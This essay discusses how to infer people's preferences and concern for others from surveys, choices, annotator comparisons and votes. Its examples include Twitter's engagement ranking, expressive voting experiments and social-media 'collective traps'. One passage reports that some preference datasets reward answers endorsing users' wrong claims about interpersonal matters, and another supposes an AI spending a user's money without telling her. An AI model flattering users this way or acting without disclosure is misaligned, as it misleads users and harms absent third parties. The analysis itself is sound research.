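A person who says she wants factual answers does tend to prefer models that other people find factual, but she may not know which features of a text make it seem factual to her. The text features were also poor measures. Warnings and caveats had almost no relation to how safe participants found an answer. This matters for learning about concern for others, since the survey item on safety asked about answers that "do not risk harm". Participants rated its importance at 80 on average but gave warnings and caveats almost no weight in their scores. A learner that measured safety by counting caveats would wrongly conclude that people say they care about harm and then ignore it.

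Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their comments on other conversations gave length less weight when they scored answers. The association held when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities, however, did not predict the weight they gave to length.

Personal information did little to help predict which answer someone would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding participants' comments improved this by 0.13 percentage points. Adding their stated priorities brought no detectable improvement, and weights learned from each participant's earlier scores didn't help either. A better model of people in general, with no personal information, improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

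In this dataset, watching people was hardly better than asking them, whereas Ellis and Huang's agent learned a good deal from two choices. The difference probably comes from the task. A couple of choices narrow down someone's attitude to risk because lotteries differ only in prizes and probabilities. AI answers differ in many more ways, and the typical participant had only six conversations.

### A feed that users say they want

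On social media, the question is more whether people stand by what they do than whether they can describe what they want. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending two minutes on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They asked about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like it.

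The engagement ranking selected angrier tweets than the chronological feed did (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more tweets hostile to political opponents (by 0.24). Users said they felt worse about the other side after reading them. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but the political ones lower (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. If time spent measures what users want, the ranking served them well, but by their own account it chose political tweets poorly.

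Milli and colleagues then built a third feed by keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted out of the roughly 20 they had seen. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing tweets that attacked the user's own side, while tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common as in the engagement feed. The feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's opponents.

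This result counts against the hope that asking people will filter out ill will. Somebody who wants to see attacks on her opponents may simply agree with the criticism, but if she enjoys seeing them attacked, her stated preference contains the same negative λ that a learner might find in her clicks. Milli and colleagues could greatly reduce the hostility without showing readers more of their own side's tweets by breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones. The users hadn't asked for that rule. It came from the researchers' view of what a good feed is, so it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

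Milli and colleagues put the third feed together afterwards, so no one has used it. The pool was also small, and about half of it came from the engagement ranking. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had included more of them. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the values expressed in posts in the feeds of 715 US users. They trace the mismatch between the feeds and users' stated values to tensions in what users engage with.

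### Looking good and feeling good

Social desirability is the tendency to give the answer that makes one look good. It matters a lot when people describe their generosity and little when they describe their taste in lotteries. If a planner asks residents whether they would walk further so that an elderly neighbour can reach the bus, they lose nothing by saying yes and may be embarrassed to say no.

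The distortion appears to be specific to moral goods. In one experiment, people said they would pay more for a project of the conservation charity WWF than they paid when the money was real. For a restaurant voucher, the two amounts did not differ. Even the real payments for the WWF project seemed higher than the same people would have made outside the experiment. A learner therefore can't avoid the problem just by replacing questions with choices, since people also care how they look when they choose. Anonymity won't remove the distortion either if people want to look good to themselves.

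Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, raised a different problem. In contingent valuation, economists ask people how much they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a clean lake, and use the answers to decide whether it is worth the cost. Kahneman and Knetsch asked some people how much they would pay for better disaster preparedness, and others how much they would pay for better rescue equipment and personnel, which were only one part of that package. Both groups named about the same amount. If the answers measured the value of what the money would provide, people should have offered more for the whole package. Kahneman and Knetsch proposed that people were paying for moral satisfaction, the good feeling that comes from contributing to a worthy cause.

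Such a feeling is one kind of expressive payoff, e, the satisfaction a person gets from choosing the moral option, whatever the outcome. Suppose somebody values the rescue equipment at $10, the full package at $40 and the feeling of having helped at $100.

| | Value of the outcome | Expressive payoff (e) | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue equipment | $10 | $100 | $110 |
| Full package | $40 | $100 | $140 |

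The package is worth four times as much to her as the equipment, but she would pay only 27% more for it. A learner that took $110 as the equipment's value would get a figure 11 times too high. She would really pay the $110, so she has not exaggerated. The $100 she would pay for the satisfaction of helping doesn't show that she is selfish, because somebody who didn't care about disaster victims would get no satisfaction from helping them. But if an AI system spent $110 of her money on rescue equipment without telling her, she would get the $10 worth of equipment and might never feel that satisfaction.

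Randall and Hoehn (1993), in *Embedding Effects in Contingent Valuation*, replied that the value of ordinary goods also depends on what else is on offer. They used estimates of household spending in the Dominican Republic to value an 80% cut in the price of rice. The cut was worth 23.3 pesos to a household when valued first, but only 14.8 when valued after cuts in the prices of nine other foods. The value fell because budgets are limited and one good can often replace another, not because households have no real preference for rice.

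This is a good reply to the claim that any such effect discredits stated values. It explains less well why separate groups, each considering only its own item, would pay the same for a part as for the whole. For it to do so, either the rest of the package would have to be worth almost nothing to people who already had the rescue equipment, or both groups would have to name everything they had set aside for good causes. A later series of 11 experiments on insensitivity to quantity generally contradicted both the budget explanation and the moral satisfaction, or "warm glow", explanation. The results suggested instead that people respond to the type of good and give little attention to the amount. On any of these accounts except Randall and Hoehn's, stated payments are better evidence of which causes people care about than of how much they value an improvement.

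The wording of the question also matters. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* found that a psychological model of altruism, in which people act on moral norms, could explain how much people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the question described the payment as a tax. A learner that pools both kinds of answer may therefore be combining amounts that reflect different motives, even though all of them are in dollars.

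### Whose preference an annotator reports

Annotators' comparisons of AI answers fall between choices and statements, and the instructions largely determine what a mark means.

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter that will get a tenant to move out, and there are two possible answers, a threatening letter that would probably work and a polite one that mentions the tenant's right to stay. An annotator asked which letter is more helpful to the landlord may well choose the threatening one. If asked which she herself prefers, she may choose the polite one because she feels for the tenant.

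Both kinds of instruction are in use. Annotators for Community Alignment were asked to choose the answer they preferred out of four. Crowdworkers for Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an older and widely used dataset, were asked to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves, according to Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. The researchers compared both datasets with Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two answers. For each dataset, they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, meaning the one that endorsed the user's claims more, and subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable one.

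| Dataset | Who judged, and how | Gap for all claims (percentage points) | Gap for wrong claims about moral or interpersonal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer, as if the request were theirs | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users voted between two answers | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries picked the answer they preferred | +1.5 | −2.3 |

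The right-hand column matters most for people outside the conversation. In an interpersonal matter, a user might wrongly claim that a friend deserved to be shouted at, and the friend isn't there to object. Chatbot Arena's voters tended to reward answers that took the user's side in such cases, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured answers that didn't. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena's votes would therefore learn to give the friend less weight than one trained on Community Alignment.

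Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the annotators' different roles help explain the contrast. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their annotators, requests and available answers. To isolate the effect of instructions, researchers would have to show similar annotators the same pairs of answers and change only the question.

A learner that ignores the annotator's instructions can misjudge her even if every mark is accurate. If it treated her mark for the threatening letter as her own preference, it would conclude that she cares little or not at all about the tenant. But she set aside her concern for the tenant because her task was to judge what would help the landlord.

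## Why people vote against their own interest

Unlike an annotator, a voter has to live with the result, but her own vote almost never decides it. A well-paid voter who supports a tax that will cost her money and fund other people's clinics may care about those people, find inequality unfair, or like being the sort of person who votes for clinics. These motives all lead to the same vote, but they might lead to different choices if the decision were hers alone. An observer who infers λ directly from her vote can therefore get it badly wrong.

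### Caring about the outcome

The altruist of the earlier sections adds λ times the others' average interest to her own. Economists have proposed other ways in which people may care about how an outcome affects others. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt suggested that people dislike inequality, especially when they are on the losing side of it. For two people, their formula is

U = r_self − envy × max(r_other − r_self, 0) − guilt × max(r_self − r_other, 0)

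where envy and guilt are numbers that differ from person to person. Envy is at least as large as guilt, and guilt is below 1, so nobody throws away her own money just to reduce her lead. Somebody with these preferences may pay to help a person who has less than she does and to hurt a person who has more, much as some of Andreoni and Miller's students did.

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2002 that people care about the total payoff and about whoever is worst off:

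U = (1 − w) × r_self + w × [m × lowest payoff + (1 − m) × total payoff]

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person puts on the group's payoffs rather than her own, and m is the share of that weight that goes to the worst-off person.

All these models can predict the same vote if the moral option is also the equal one. *Ethical versus Selfish Motivations and Turnout in Small and Large Electorates* (Morton and Tyran, 2012) uses two elections in which the predictions differ. In both, a voter got 19 Danish kroner if her own party won, and supporters of the other party each got 5. If the other party won, she got 15, and its supporters each got 15 in one election and 19 in the other. The table shows each result's value to her under each model, counting one supporter of each party and using made-up weights.

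| Her preferences | Own party wins (19 for her, 5 for the other) | Other party wins, equal (15, 15) | Other party wins, unequal (15, 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| Altruism (λ = 0.5) | 21.5 | 22.5 | 24.5 |
| Inequality aversion (envy 0.5, guilt 0.3) | 14.8 | 15 | 13 |
| Total and worst-off (w = 0.5, m = 0.5) | 16.75 | 18.75 | 19.75 |

The inequality-averse voter supports the other party only when it would make everyone equal. The altruist and the voter who cares about the total have more reason to support that party when it would put its own supporters ahead, because those supporters then gain more.

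Morton and Tyran ran these elections online with 1,062 Danish adults, split into two camps of equal size. Among voters who stood to lose 4 kroner, 11% voted for the other party in the equal election and 15% in the unequal one. In a second experiment with 753 adults, two-thirds of whom belonged to the camp that stood to lose, the figures were about 9% and 10%. The differences are small, and the second is not statistically significant, but neither goes in the direction that inequality aversion predicts.

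Fehr and Schmidt's model did better in a 2006 study, in which Jean-Robert Tyran and Rupert Sausgruber used it to predict laboratory votes on redistribution. It was far more accurate than assuming that everyone votes for whatever earns them the most money. But redistribution usually also raises the lowest payoff, so such results don't show that people care about inequality itself.

### Caring about the act

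Other motives have more to do with the act of voting than with the result. Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, call a vote instrumental if its only purpose is to influence the outcome, and expressive if the voter gets utility from the act of voting. The donor in the previous section would also get this utility, the expressive payoff e, from voting for disaster relief, whether or not the measure passed.

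A voter might also act as she would want everyone to act. Alger, Dierks and Laslier (2025), in *Does universalization ethics justify participation in large elections?*, call such a person *Homo moralis*. She asks what her own payoff would be if a share κ (kappa) of her group did as she does. At κ = 0 she is selfish, and at κ = 1 she imagines that everybody does the same. Suppose her party's victory is worth 5 to her and going to the polls lowers her payoff by 1. At κ = 1 she compares a payoff of 4 if all the party's supporters vote and win with a payoff of 0 if they all stay at home and lose, so she votes even though she knows that her own ballot won't decide the election.

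This rule differs from altruism because the payoff she considers is her own. If the ballot is about a tax that would cost every voter 4 and benefit only outsiders, she votes no, because she would lose 4 if everyone voted yes. She considers the other side's interests only if she imagines that she might have been on it. Alger and colleagues build this into one version of their model, in which a voter chooses her rule as if she didn't yet know which candidate she would support.

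Even *Homo moralis* often abstains. In a winner-take-all election, the model mostly predicts that only the loyal voters who always vote will turn out. A tie between the two sides would not be stable, because either could win by raising its turnout slightly. If the parties share power according to their votes, every increase in turnout brings some benefit, and the model predicts that some of the other voters will turn out too.

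### The price of a moral vote

Suppose a ballot offers a selfish option and a moral one. If the moral option wins, the voter loses c and the others gain B on average. Her vote decides the result with probability p. If it doesn't, the moral option wins with some probability q, however she votes. Her two possible votes are then worth

moral vote: p(λB − c) + (1 − p)q(λB − c) + e

selfish vote: (1 − p)q(λB − c)

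The part with q is the same in both lines and cancels out, so she votes for the moral option when

p(λB − c) + e > 0

Suppose a voter loses c = 4 if the moral option wins, while others gain B = 10. She weights their gain at λ = 0.2, so it is worth 2 to her and her net loss is 2. Voting for the moral option also gives her an expressive payoff of e = 0.3, whether or not it wins. If she decides alone (p = 1), a moral vote is worth −2 + 0.3 = −1.7, so she chooses the selfish option. If her vote has a one-in-ten chance of deciding the outcome, a moral vote is worth −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, so she votes for the moral option. She switches at p = 0.15, where the expected loss of 0.15 × 2 equals the expressive payoff.

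The next table compares her with three voters who get no expressive payoff. Each number is the value of a moral vote minus the value of a selfish one.

| Voter | p = 1 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (λ = 0, e = 0) | −4 | −0.4 | −0.04 |
| Mild altruist (λ = 0.2, e = 0) | −2 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| Strong altruist (λ = 0.5, e = 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Mild altruist who likes to vote morally (λ = 0.2, e = 0.3) | −1.7 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

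When e is zero, p changes the size of the number but not its sign. A pure altruist therefore votes for whatever she would choose as a dictator, whether she lives in a village or a large country. At p = 0.1, the strong altruist and the mild altruist with an expressive payoff have equally strong reasons to vote morally. An observer would have to see them decide at a higher p to learn that the mild altruist would keep the money.

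Economists call this the low-cost theory of expressive voting. Gordon Tullock put forward an early version in 1971. *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2009) argues from the theory that large elections are more likely than small ones to choose the option voters consider morally better, even if the voters' preferences are the same. In the extreme case, a large electorate adopts a policy that every voter would have rejected if deciding alone.

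An altruist may still care more about an election when the electorate is larger, if she cares about each person rather than about the average. Evren (2012), in *Altruism and Voting*, models a voter who gives every other person's gain a fixed weight ψ (psi), so her total concern grows with the population. If her candidate's victory is worth u to her and to each of n other people, her vote is worth u × (1 + ψn) × p to her, where p is the probability that it decides the election. If u is 100 and ψ is 0.1, her vote is worth about 10 when there are 10,000 other people and p is 1 in 10,000. It is still worth about 10 when there are a million other people and p is one in a million, because the number of people who would benefit has grown as fast as p has fallen.

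Evren shows that p falls this slowly when voters are unsure how many altruists each side has. If they know, p usually falls much faster, and altruists stay home too. The model also implies that this voter would give up about 10 million to decide the larger election herself. Evren considers such huge sacrifices a drawback of taking the altruism literally, and offers an alternative in which people get a payoff from doing what they believe is best for society. In any case, an experimenter who lowers p by enlarging the group may also raise λB.

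Carelessness can look like expressive voting too. Suppose the mild altruist with e = 0 follows the logistic rule with β = 1. She votes for the moral option 12% of the time at p = 1 and 45% of the time at p = 0.1. Her motives are the same in both cases, but at p = 0.1 a mistaken vote has so little consequence that she hardly avoids it. The voter with e = 0.3 goes from 15% to 52% over the same range, and a small experiment would struggle to distinguish the two patterns. Only the last few percentage points, above 50%, can't come from noise.

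### When voting itself has a cost

Altruists and expressive voters are easier to tell apart when voting has a cost. In a draft of the moral bias paper, Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2006) tested this with 29 students at Northwestern University. In each round, a computer divided the students into A types and B types. Option A gave everybody about 1 unit. Option B gave the B types 1.25 units and the A types nothing. Only some of the B types, the "active" ones, could vote, so every voter had a selfish reason to prefer B. Voting cost 0.1 units and abstaining was free. The computer then picked one active student at random and carried out her vote, or tossed a coin if she had abstained. With n active students, p was therefore 1/n.

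Option A costs an active student c = 0.25. If k is the cost of voting, she prefers voting for A to abstaining when

(p/2) × (λB − c) + e > k

and she prefers voting for B to abstaining when (p/2) × (c − λB) > k. The division by two is there because the coin would have picked her option half the time anyway. For an altruist to whom the others' gain is worth 0.75, and an expressive voter with e = 0.15 and no concern for the outcome beyond her own money, the best choices are as follows.

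| Active students | p | Selfish voter | Altruist (λB = 0.75, e = 0) | Expressive voter (λ = 0, e = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | votes for B | votes for A | votes for B |
| 2 | 1/2 | abstains | votes for A | abstains |
| 3 | 1/3 | abstains | abstains | votes for A |

As p falls, the altruist stops voting because her vote achieves too little to justify the effort. The expressive voter starts voting for A because doing so no longer costs her much in expected earnings. Moral bias can therefore arise both because some people change their vote and because people with a large e make up a growing share of those who still vote.

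In the experiment, students voted for B much less often as p fell. Votes for A did not change detectably relative to abstentions, although selfish voters and pure altruists should both have abstained more. Feddersen and colleagues take this as evidence that some students were expressive voters. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the estimate for A is too imprecise to rule out a substantial fall or rise.

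A calculation in the same draft is stronger evidence against pure altruism. Without an expressive payoff, the students' votes would make sense only if an active B type valued an A type's payoff as much as her own and an inactive B type's payoff four times as much as her own. Hardly anyone has such preferences, and the inactive B types weren't the ones who risked getting nothing. But students voted for A more often when more A types stood to benefit, so a person who votes for the satisfaction of doing right may still consider how much good the option would do before deciding what is right.

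According to Morton and Tyran's summary of the published experiment, about as many people voted for the moral option as for the selfish one, and moral votes became more common as p fell. Option A was better for the majority, more equal, better for the worst-off and higher in total. The experiment can therefore test for an expressive payoff, but it can't show which idea of morality the voters were expressing.

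### Other tests of the low-cost theory

In an early experiment, people voted on whether to receive cash themselves or have money donated to charity on their behalf, with different probabilities that their vote would decide the outcome. The results weakly supported the low-cost theory but did not replicate when the experimenters changed the parameters.

In Tyran's *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict* (2002), participants voted on a proposal to tax everyone in the room and donate the revenue. They also reported what they expected to happen, so Tyran could check whether those who expected their vote to matter less were more willing to support the donation. They were not, although expressive voting was common. Expectations seemed to affect what a voter gained from a moral vote rather than what the vote cost her. In the formula, e would then depend on what she thinks other people will do, so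 a learner could not carry an estimate of e from one referendum to the next, even for the same person and the same cause.

Shayo and Harel (2012), in *Non-consequentialist voting*, varied p, the probability that a subject's vote would decide the outcome, and kept the rest of the decision the same. Votes changed with p by enough to imply that at least 12.5% of the subjects cared about how they voted apart from the outcome. This is a minimum because changing p reveals only the people whose votes change. Someone who gets a very large benefit, e, from the act of voting morally would do so at every p in the experiment, and an observer would take her for an altruist.

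Another laboratory experiment found no such effect. Its 459 subjects, in groups of nine, played rock-paper-scissors and then decided whether to redistribute money within the group. Some groups held a referendum. In others, one member was the dictator, and the rest, whom the researchers called peons, only reported what they would have done. Group size stayed the same, so the number of people who would benefit didn't differ between roles. If the low-cost theory were right, a subject's own monetary interest should have mattered most to dictators and least to peons, but it mattered about equally to all of them. The researchers had asked peons to imagine being the dictator, so they may have answered as if they were, but leaving them out did not change the conclusion. The subjects' political views also predicted their choices, and the result suggests that those views mattered as much to people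 who decided the outcome as to people who did not.

Varying the size of the electorate hasn't produced a clear pattern either. Wiese and Jong-A-Pin (2017) found mixed results in *Expressive voting and political ideology in a laboratory democracy*. Most laboratory electorates are tiny, however, and Morton and Tyran's Danish elections are a much harder test. Their first experiment had electorates of 6, 60 and 600. The second had 6, 30 and 300, and a majority voter's chance of casting the deciding vote fell from about 42% in the smallest electorate to around one in a trillion in the largest. Moral voting did not increase significantly with size in either experiment, and in the first it was somewhat lower among 600 voters than among 60.

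At a pivot probability of one in a trillion, a moral vote costs nothing in expected earnings, and the formula reduces to the sign of e. Anyone with even a slight taste for voting morally should then do so. Yet only about a tenth of the voters in the larger camp did. Most of the others who voted supported their own party, and they paid 1 or 5 kroner to do so. Morton and Tyran conclude that these voters got some satisfaction from voting for the party that paid them more. People can therefore get an expressive payoff from the selfish option. The low-cost theory predicts moral elections only if people like to express their morality, and many may prefer to express loyalty to their side.

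Morton and Tyran also included a baseline election to measure how often people vote against their own interest without a moral reason. In the second experiment, about 3% of the larger camp voted for the other party in the baseline, compared with 9% and 10% in the two moral elections. This comparison probably overstates moral voting, because the other party's victory would have cost these voters 10 kroner in the baseline but only 4 in the moral elections, so a mistaken vote risked less money there.

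Members of the smaller camp also voted against their own interest. In the equal election, 15% of them voted for the majority's party, although its victory would have cost them 10 kroner, lowered the total payoff and left them with far less than the majority. Morton and Tyran call this bandwagon voting, though they accept that some of it was error. A learner that treated every vote against self-interest as concern for others would find more altruists in this camp than in the one that had a moral reason to switch.

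There is better evidence that some of the moral votes were sincere. Of the participants in the second experiment, 658 had earlier played a dictator game in which they could take up to 75 kroner from a stranger or give up to 75 of their own. In the larger camp, those who had taken everything voted for the other party 4% of the time, compared with 9% for the rest. The concern these voters showed in the election also affected what they did when the decision was theirs alone, so their votes can't have been only a way to express concern at little cost to themselves.

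All these calculations use the true p, but voters may believe it is higher or lower. In a field experiment during real elections, researchers asked voters how close they expected the result to be and then gave them information from polls. Voters had greatly overestimated the chance of an extremely close result. They revised their beliefs, but neither their turnout nor their choice of candidate changed. In the laboratory, however, Duffy and Tavits, in *Beliefs and voting decisions*, found that people who thought their vote more likely to be decisive were more likely to vote, though the relationship was weaker than theory predicts. A learner that used the true pivot probability in its choice model would often attribute to voters a calculation they had not made.

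### Voters who prefer not to know

In most of these experiments, participants could see who would gain and who would lose. An experiment with 376 people in Innsbruck let some participants avoid this information. Participants made 24 choices between two options that differed in how much they paid and how much money went to carbon offsets, which reduce greenhouse gas emissions elsewhere. Some decided alone, as if buying a product. Others voted in groups of 3 or 11, and the rest were in groups of 3 where a computer picked one member's choice at random.

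When everyone could see the contributions to the offsets, people in groups of 11 voted selfishly less often than people in groups of 3, as the low-cost theory predicts. This difference appeared only when the greener option cost little. But people who decided alone were the least selfish overall, even though their choice was certain to decide the outcome (p = 1). The researchers' explanation is that a green vote in a group also reduces the other members' earnings. So a vote that looks selfish may be partly meant to help the rest of the group. A model of such a voter would need separate values of λ for her group and for everyone affected by the climate.

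In the other half of the experiment, the contribution linked to one option was hidden until the participant clicked a button. A click nominally cost one cent, but rounding meant it never reduced anyone's earnings. Choices generally became more selfish, and the differences between the settings disappeared. Selfishness increased most clearly among people deciding alone and in groups of 11, who had made the greenest choices when no contribution was hidden.

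The paper's model explains this with e, the discomfort that a person avoids by choosing the greener option. If she doesn't know which option is greener, she can take the better-paid one with less discomfort and still think well of herself. This works just as well when p is small. Among those in groups of 11 who clicked to find out, only 18% chose selfishly when their earnings and the climate were in conflict, but this group was self-selected because its members wanted to know.

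Some people may have left the button unclicked through inattention. That can't be the whole explanation, because many others clicked, learned that the option that paid them more was worse for the climate, and chose it anyway. If clicking had felt like much effort, people who intended to choose selfishly all along would have had no reason to do it. In real elections, finding out how a policy affects other people takes far more effort than a click. An expressive payoff measured when people can plainly see the consequences is therefore likely to overstate how morally they vote elsewhere.

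### Sharing the blame

A group decision can also make people less moral. In *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) had groups of three vote on whether to take money that was meant for a donation. People voted for taking it more often when more votes were required. The effect remained when the researchers looked only at pivotal votes, which are certain to decide the matter, so the explanation can't be that p fell because people expected the others to block the taking. The researchers attribute the effect to guilt sharing and separate two motives behind it: people feel less responsible when others have agreed to the same act, and they like the group to reach a consensus.

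The formula can account for this if e depends on how many people share the decision. Suppose that taking the money is worth 2 to a voter after accounting for her concern for the recipients, but she would feel guilt worth 3 if she made the decision alone, so she refuses. If two others must agree and she feels only a third of the guilt, taking the money is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to her, so she votes for it even though her λ is the same.

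In 2020 Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech reported an experiment in which a small chance of being decisive had the opposite effect from what the low-cost theory predicts. Participants could receive money if they agreed to the killing of a mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if at least one member agreed. A larger share of people agreed in groups than alone.

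This result and the low-cost theory can both be right, because the money worked differently. In an election, the voter loses c only if the moral option wins, so a small p makes a moral vote cheap. In the mouse experiment, a participant who refused gave up her money for certain, and only the benefit of refusing depended on the others. The condition for the moral choice becomes

pλB − c + e > 0

Suppose a participant values a mouse's life at 5 and the money at 4, and e is 0.3. Alone, she refuses the money, since 5 − 4 + 0.3 is positive. In the group, the eight mice's lives are worth 40 to her. But if each of the seven others has a 60% chance of refusing, the chance her refusal will save the mice is 0.6 to the power of seven, or about 3%. Refusing is then worth roughly 1.1 − 4 + 0.3 = −2.6, so she takes the money.

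A small p can therefore make people look more or less generous, depending on whether their own payoff is tied to the group's decision or to their individual choice. This distinction also matters for people who each supply one of the thousands of answers used to train an AI system.

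## Choosing for oneself and choosing a rule for everyone

Suppose two students use the same social media app, and each can stay or leave. Compared with the app not existing, each is $30 worse off if both stay. If only one stays, she is $40 better off because she hears about every trend first, and the other is $90 worse off because she misses out on whatever happens there. In each cell below, the first number is one student's and the second is the other's.

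| | The other uses it | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −30, −30 | 40, −90 |
| She doesn't | −90, 40 | 0, 0 |

Both students are selfish (λ = 0). Each does better by using the app whatever the other does, since she gets −30 rather than −90 if the other uses it and 40 rather than 0 if the other doesn't. So both use it. But each would prefer that neither did, and would vote for a ban however small the chance that her vote decides it. Each would want at least $60 to leave alone, but would pay up to $30 for both of them to leave. These amounts are consistent because the first compares −30 with −90 and the second compares −30 with 0.

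A learner that saw only her use of the app would conclude that it is worth $60 to her. She would lose that much if she alone left, but this doesn't show that she is glad the app exists. A learner that saw only her vote for the ban might wrongly conclude that she cares about the other student.

### A product that its users would ban

The payoffs in the table are rounded from an experiment on TikTok. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment, which asked US college students about deactivating their accounts for four weeks. The students first said how much they would want to be paid to deactivate alone. They then said how much they would want if the researchers also offered to pay the other participating students at their university to deactivate. Finally, they chose between everyone keeping their accounts and all participants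 deactivating, and the researchers worked out how much each student would pay, or want to be paid, for all participants to deactivate. The researchers repeated the experiment with Instagram.

| Average among users | TikTok (291 users) | Instagram (230 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Wanted to leave when others had the same offer | $40 | $36 |
| Would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
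| Share who were worse off because the platform exists | 64% | 48% |

Students without an account would pay even more for the others to leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. Although Instagram users would pay on average for everyone to leave, the median user would have wanted about $10 to accept it. In the version that Bursztyn and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025, the value of both platforms is still positive by the standard measure but negative when the harm to non-users is included.

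Purely selfish students could have given all these answers, and many described a coordination problem in their own words. The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 79% of the Instagram group and 40% of the TikTok group. But 35% of the TikTok group mentioned addiction. When users ranked three scenarios, 35% of TikTok users put "only I deactivate" ahead of both everyone leaving and nobody leaving. Someone who would like to quit alone but doesn't has a self-control problem that her classmates' leaving wouldn't necessarily solve.

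Concern for others could also have influenced the students' choices. If a student chose for everyone to leave, the researchers would pay her classmates the amounts they required, so a kind student might have chosen it to get them the money. To check for other explanations, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same procedure with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Users of those apps wanted, on average, to be paid to accept everyone leaving, although their classmates would have received money too. Generosity with the researchers' money therefore can't explain much of the result. A student may still have believed that TikTok was bad for her classmates, and the amounts don't separate this belief from her own fear of missing out.

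Students had less at stake than it appeared when they answered about everyone leaving, because their answers would count only if the researchers recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of this at 45% on average, which seems very optimistic. When the researchers tried an in-person version at the University of Chicago, they got 11 usable responses from active users. However, students who thought the mass deactivation was more likely valued the platform's existence even less, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they had answered carelessly because nothing was at stake.

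The sample is a bigger problem. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% in the main sample. The experiment therefore probably overstates how many students feel trapped. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, qualifies the finding with the phrase "at least among the college students in this experiment".

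Evidence for similar traps elsewhere is weaker. In surveys with no money at stake, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves said they would prefer a world without those brands, and 91% of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year.

### Rules that exempt the person choosing

If selfish and caring people would both vote for a ban, a learner needs other questions to tell them apart. The next table applies U = r_self + λ × r_other to the two students. Each number is how much better or worse a change would be for her, compared with both students using the app.

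| Her altruism weight | Only she leaves | Both leave | Only the other leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | −60 | +30 | +70 |
| λ = 0.5 | −25 | +45 | +40 |
| λ = 1 | +10 | +60 | +10 |

For example, a student with λ = 0.5 now has a utility of −30 + 0.5 × (−30) = −45. If only she left, it would fall to −90 + 0.5 × 40 = −70. All three students want a rule under which both leave, so the learner cannot infer their λ from their votes on it. But the selfish student would most like a rule that applied to everybody except her. A student with λ above 4/9 prefers a rule that binds both to one that exempts her, and with λ above 6/7 she would leave without any rule.

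Surveys about driverless cars found something close to the selfish pattern. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) report six online surveys of US residents about cars that can save either their passenger or people on the road. In the first, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the fourth, 267 respondents divided 100 points among ways of programming a car. They gave the program that would kill the passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one they would buy.

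Even a selfish person could want other people to buy cars that minimise deaths. Suppose an accident must kill either a car's one passenger or ten pedestrians, and she is equally likely to be any of the eleven. Her chance of dying is ten in eleven if cars protect their passengers, but one in eleven if they minimise deaths. She would be safest if her own car protected her and all other cars minimised deaths. If every car, including hers, had to follow the same rule, she would choose the one that minimises deaths.

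A selfish person in this position should therefore welcome a law that binds everyone, but Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents did not. In the last survey, of 393 people, average support for the government regulating such sacrifices was between 36 and 48 out of 100, even when respondents imagined that only they would die. The median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it. The coordination problem explains why people want others to buy the self-sacrificing car, but not why they oppose the law. Perhaps they pictured themselves in the car rather than on the pavement, or didn't trust the government with the decision.

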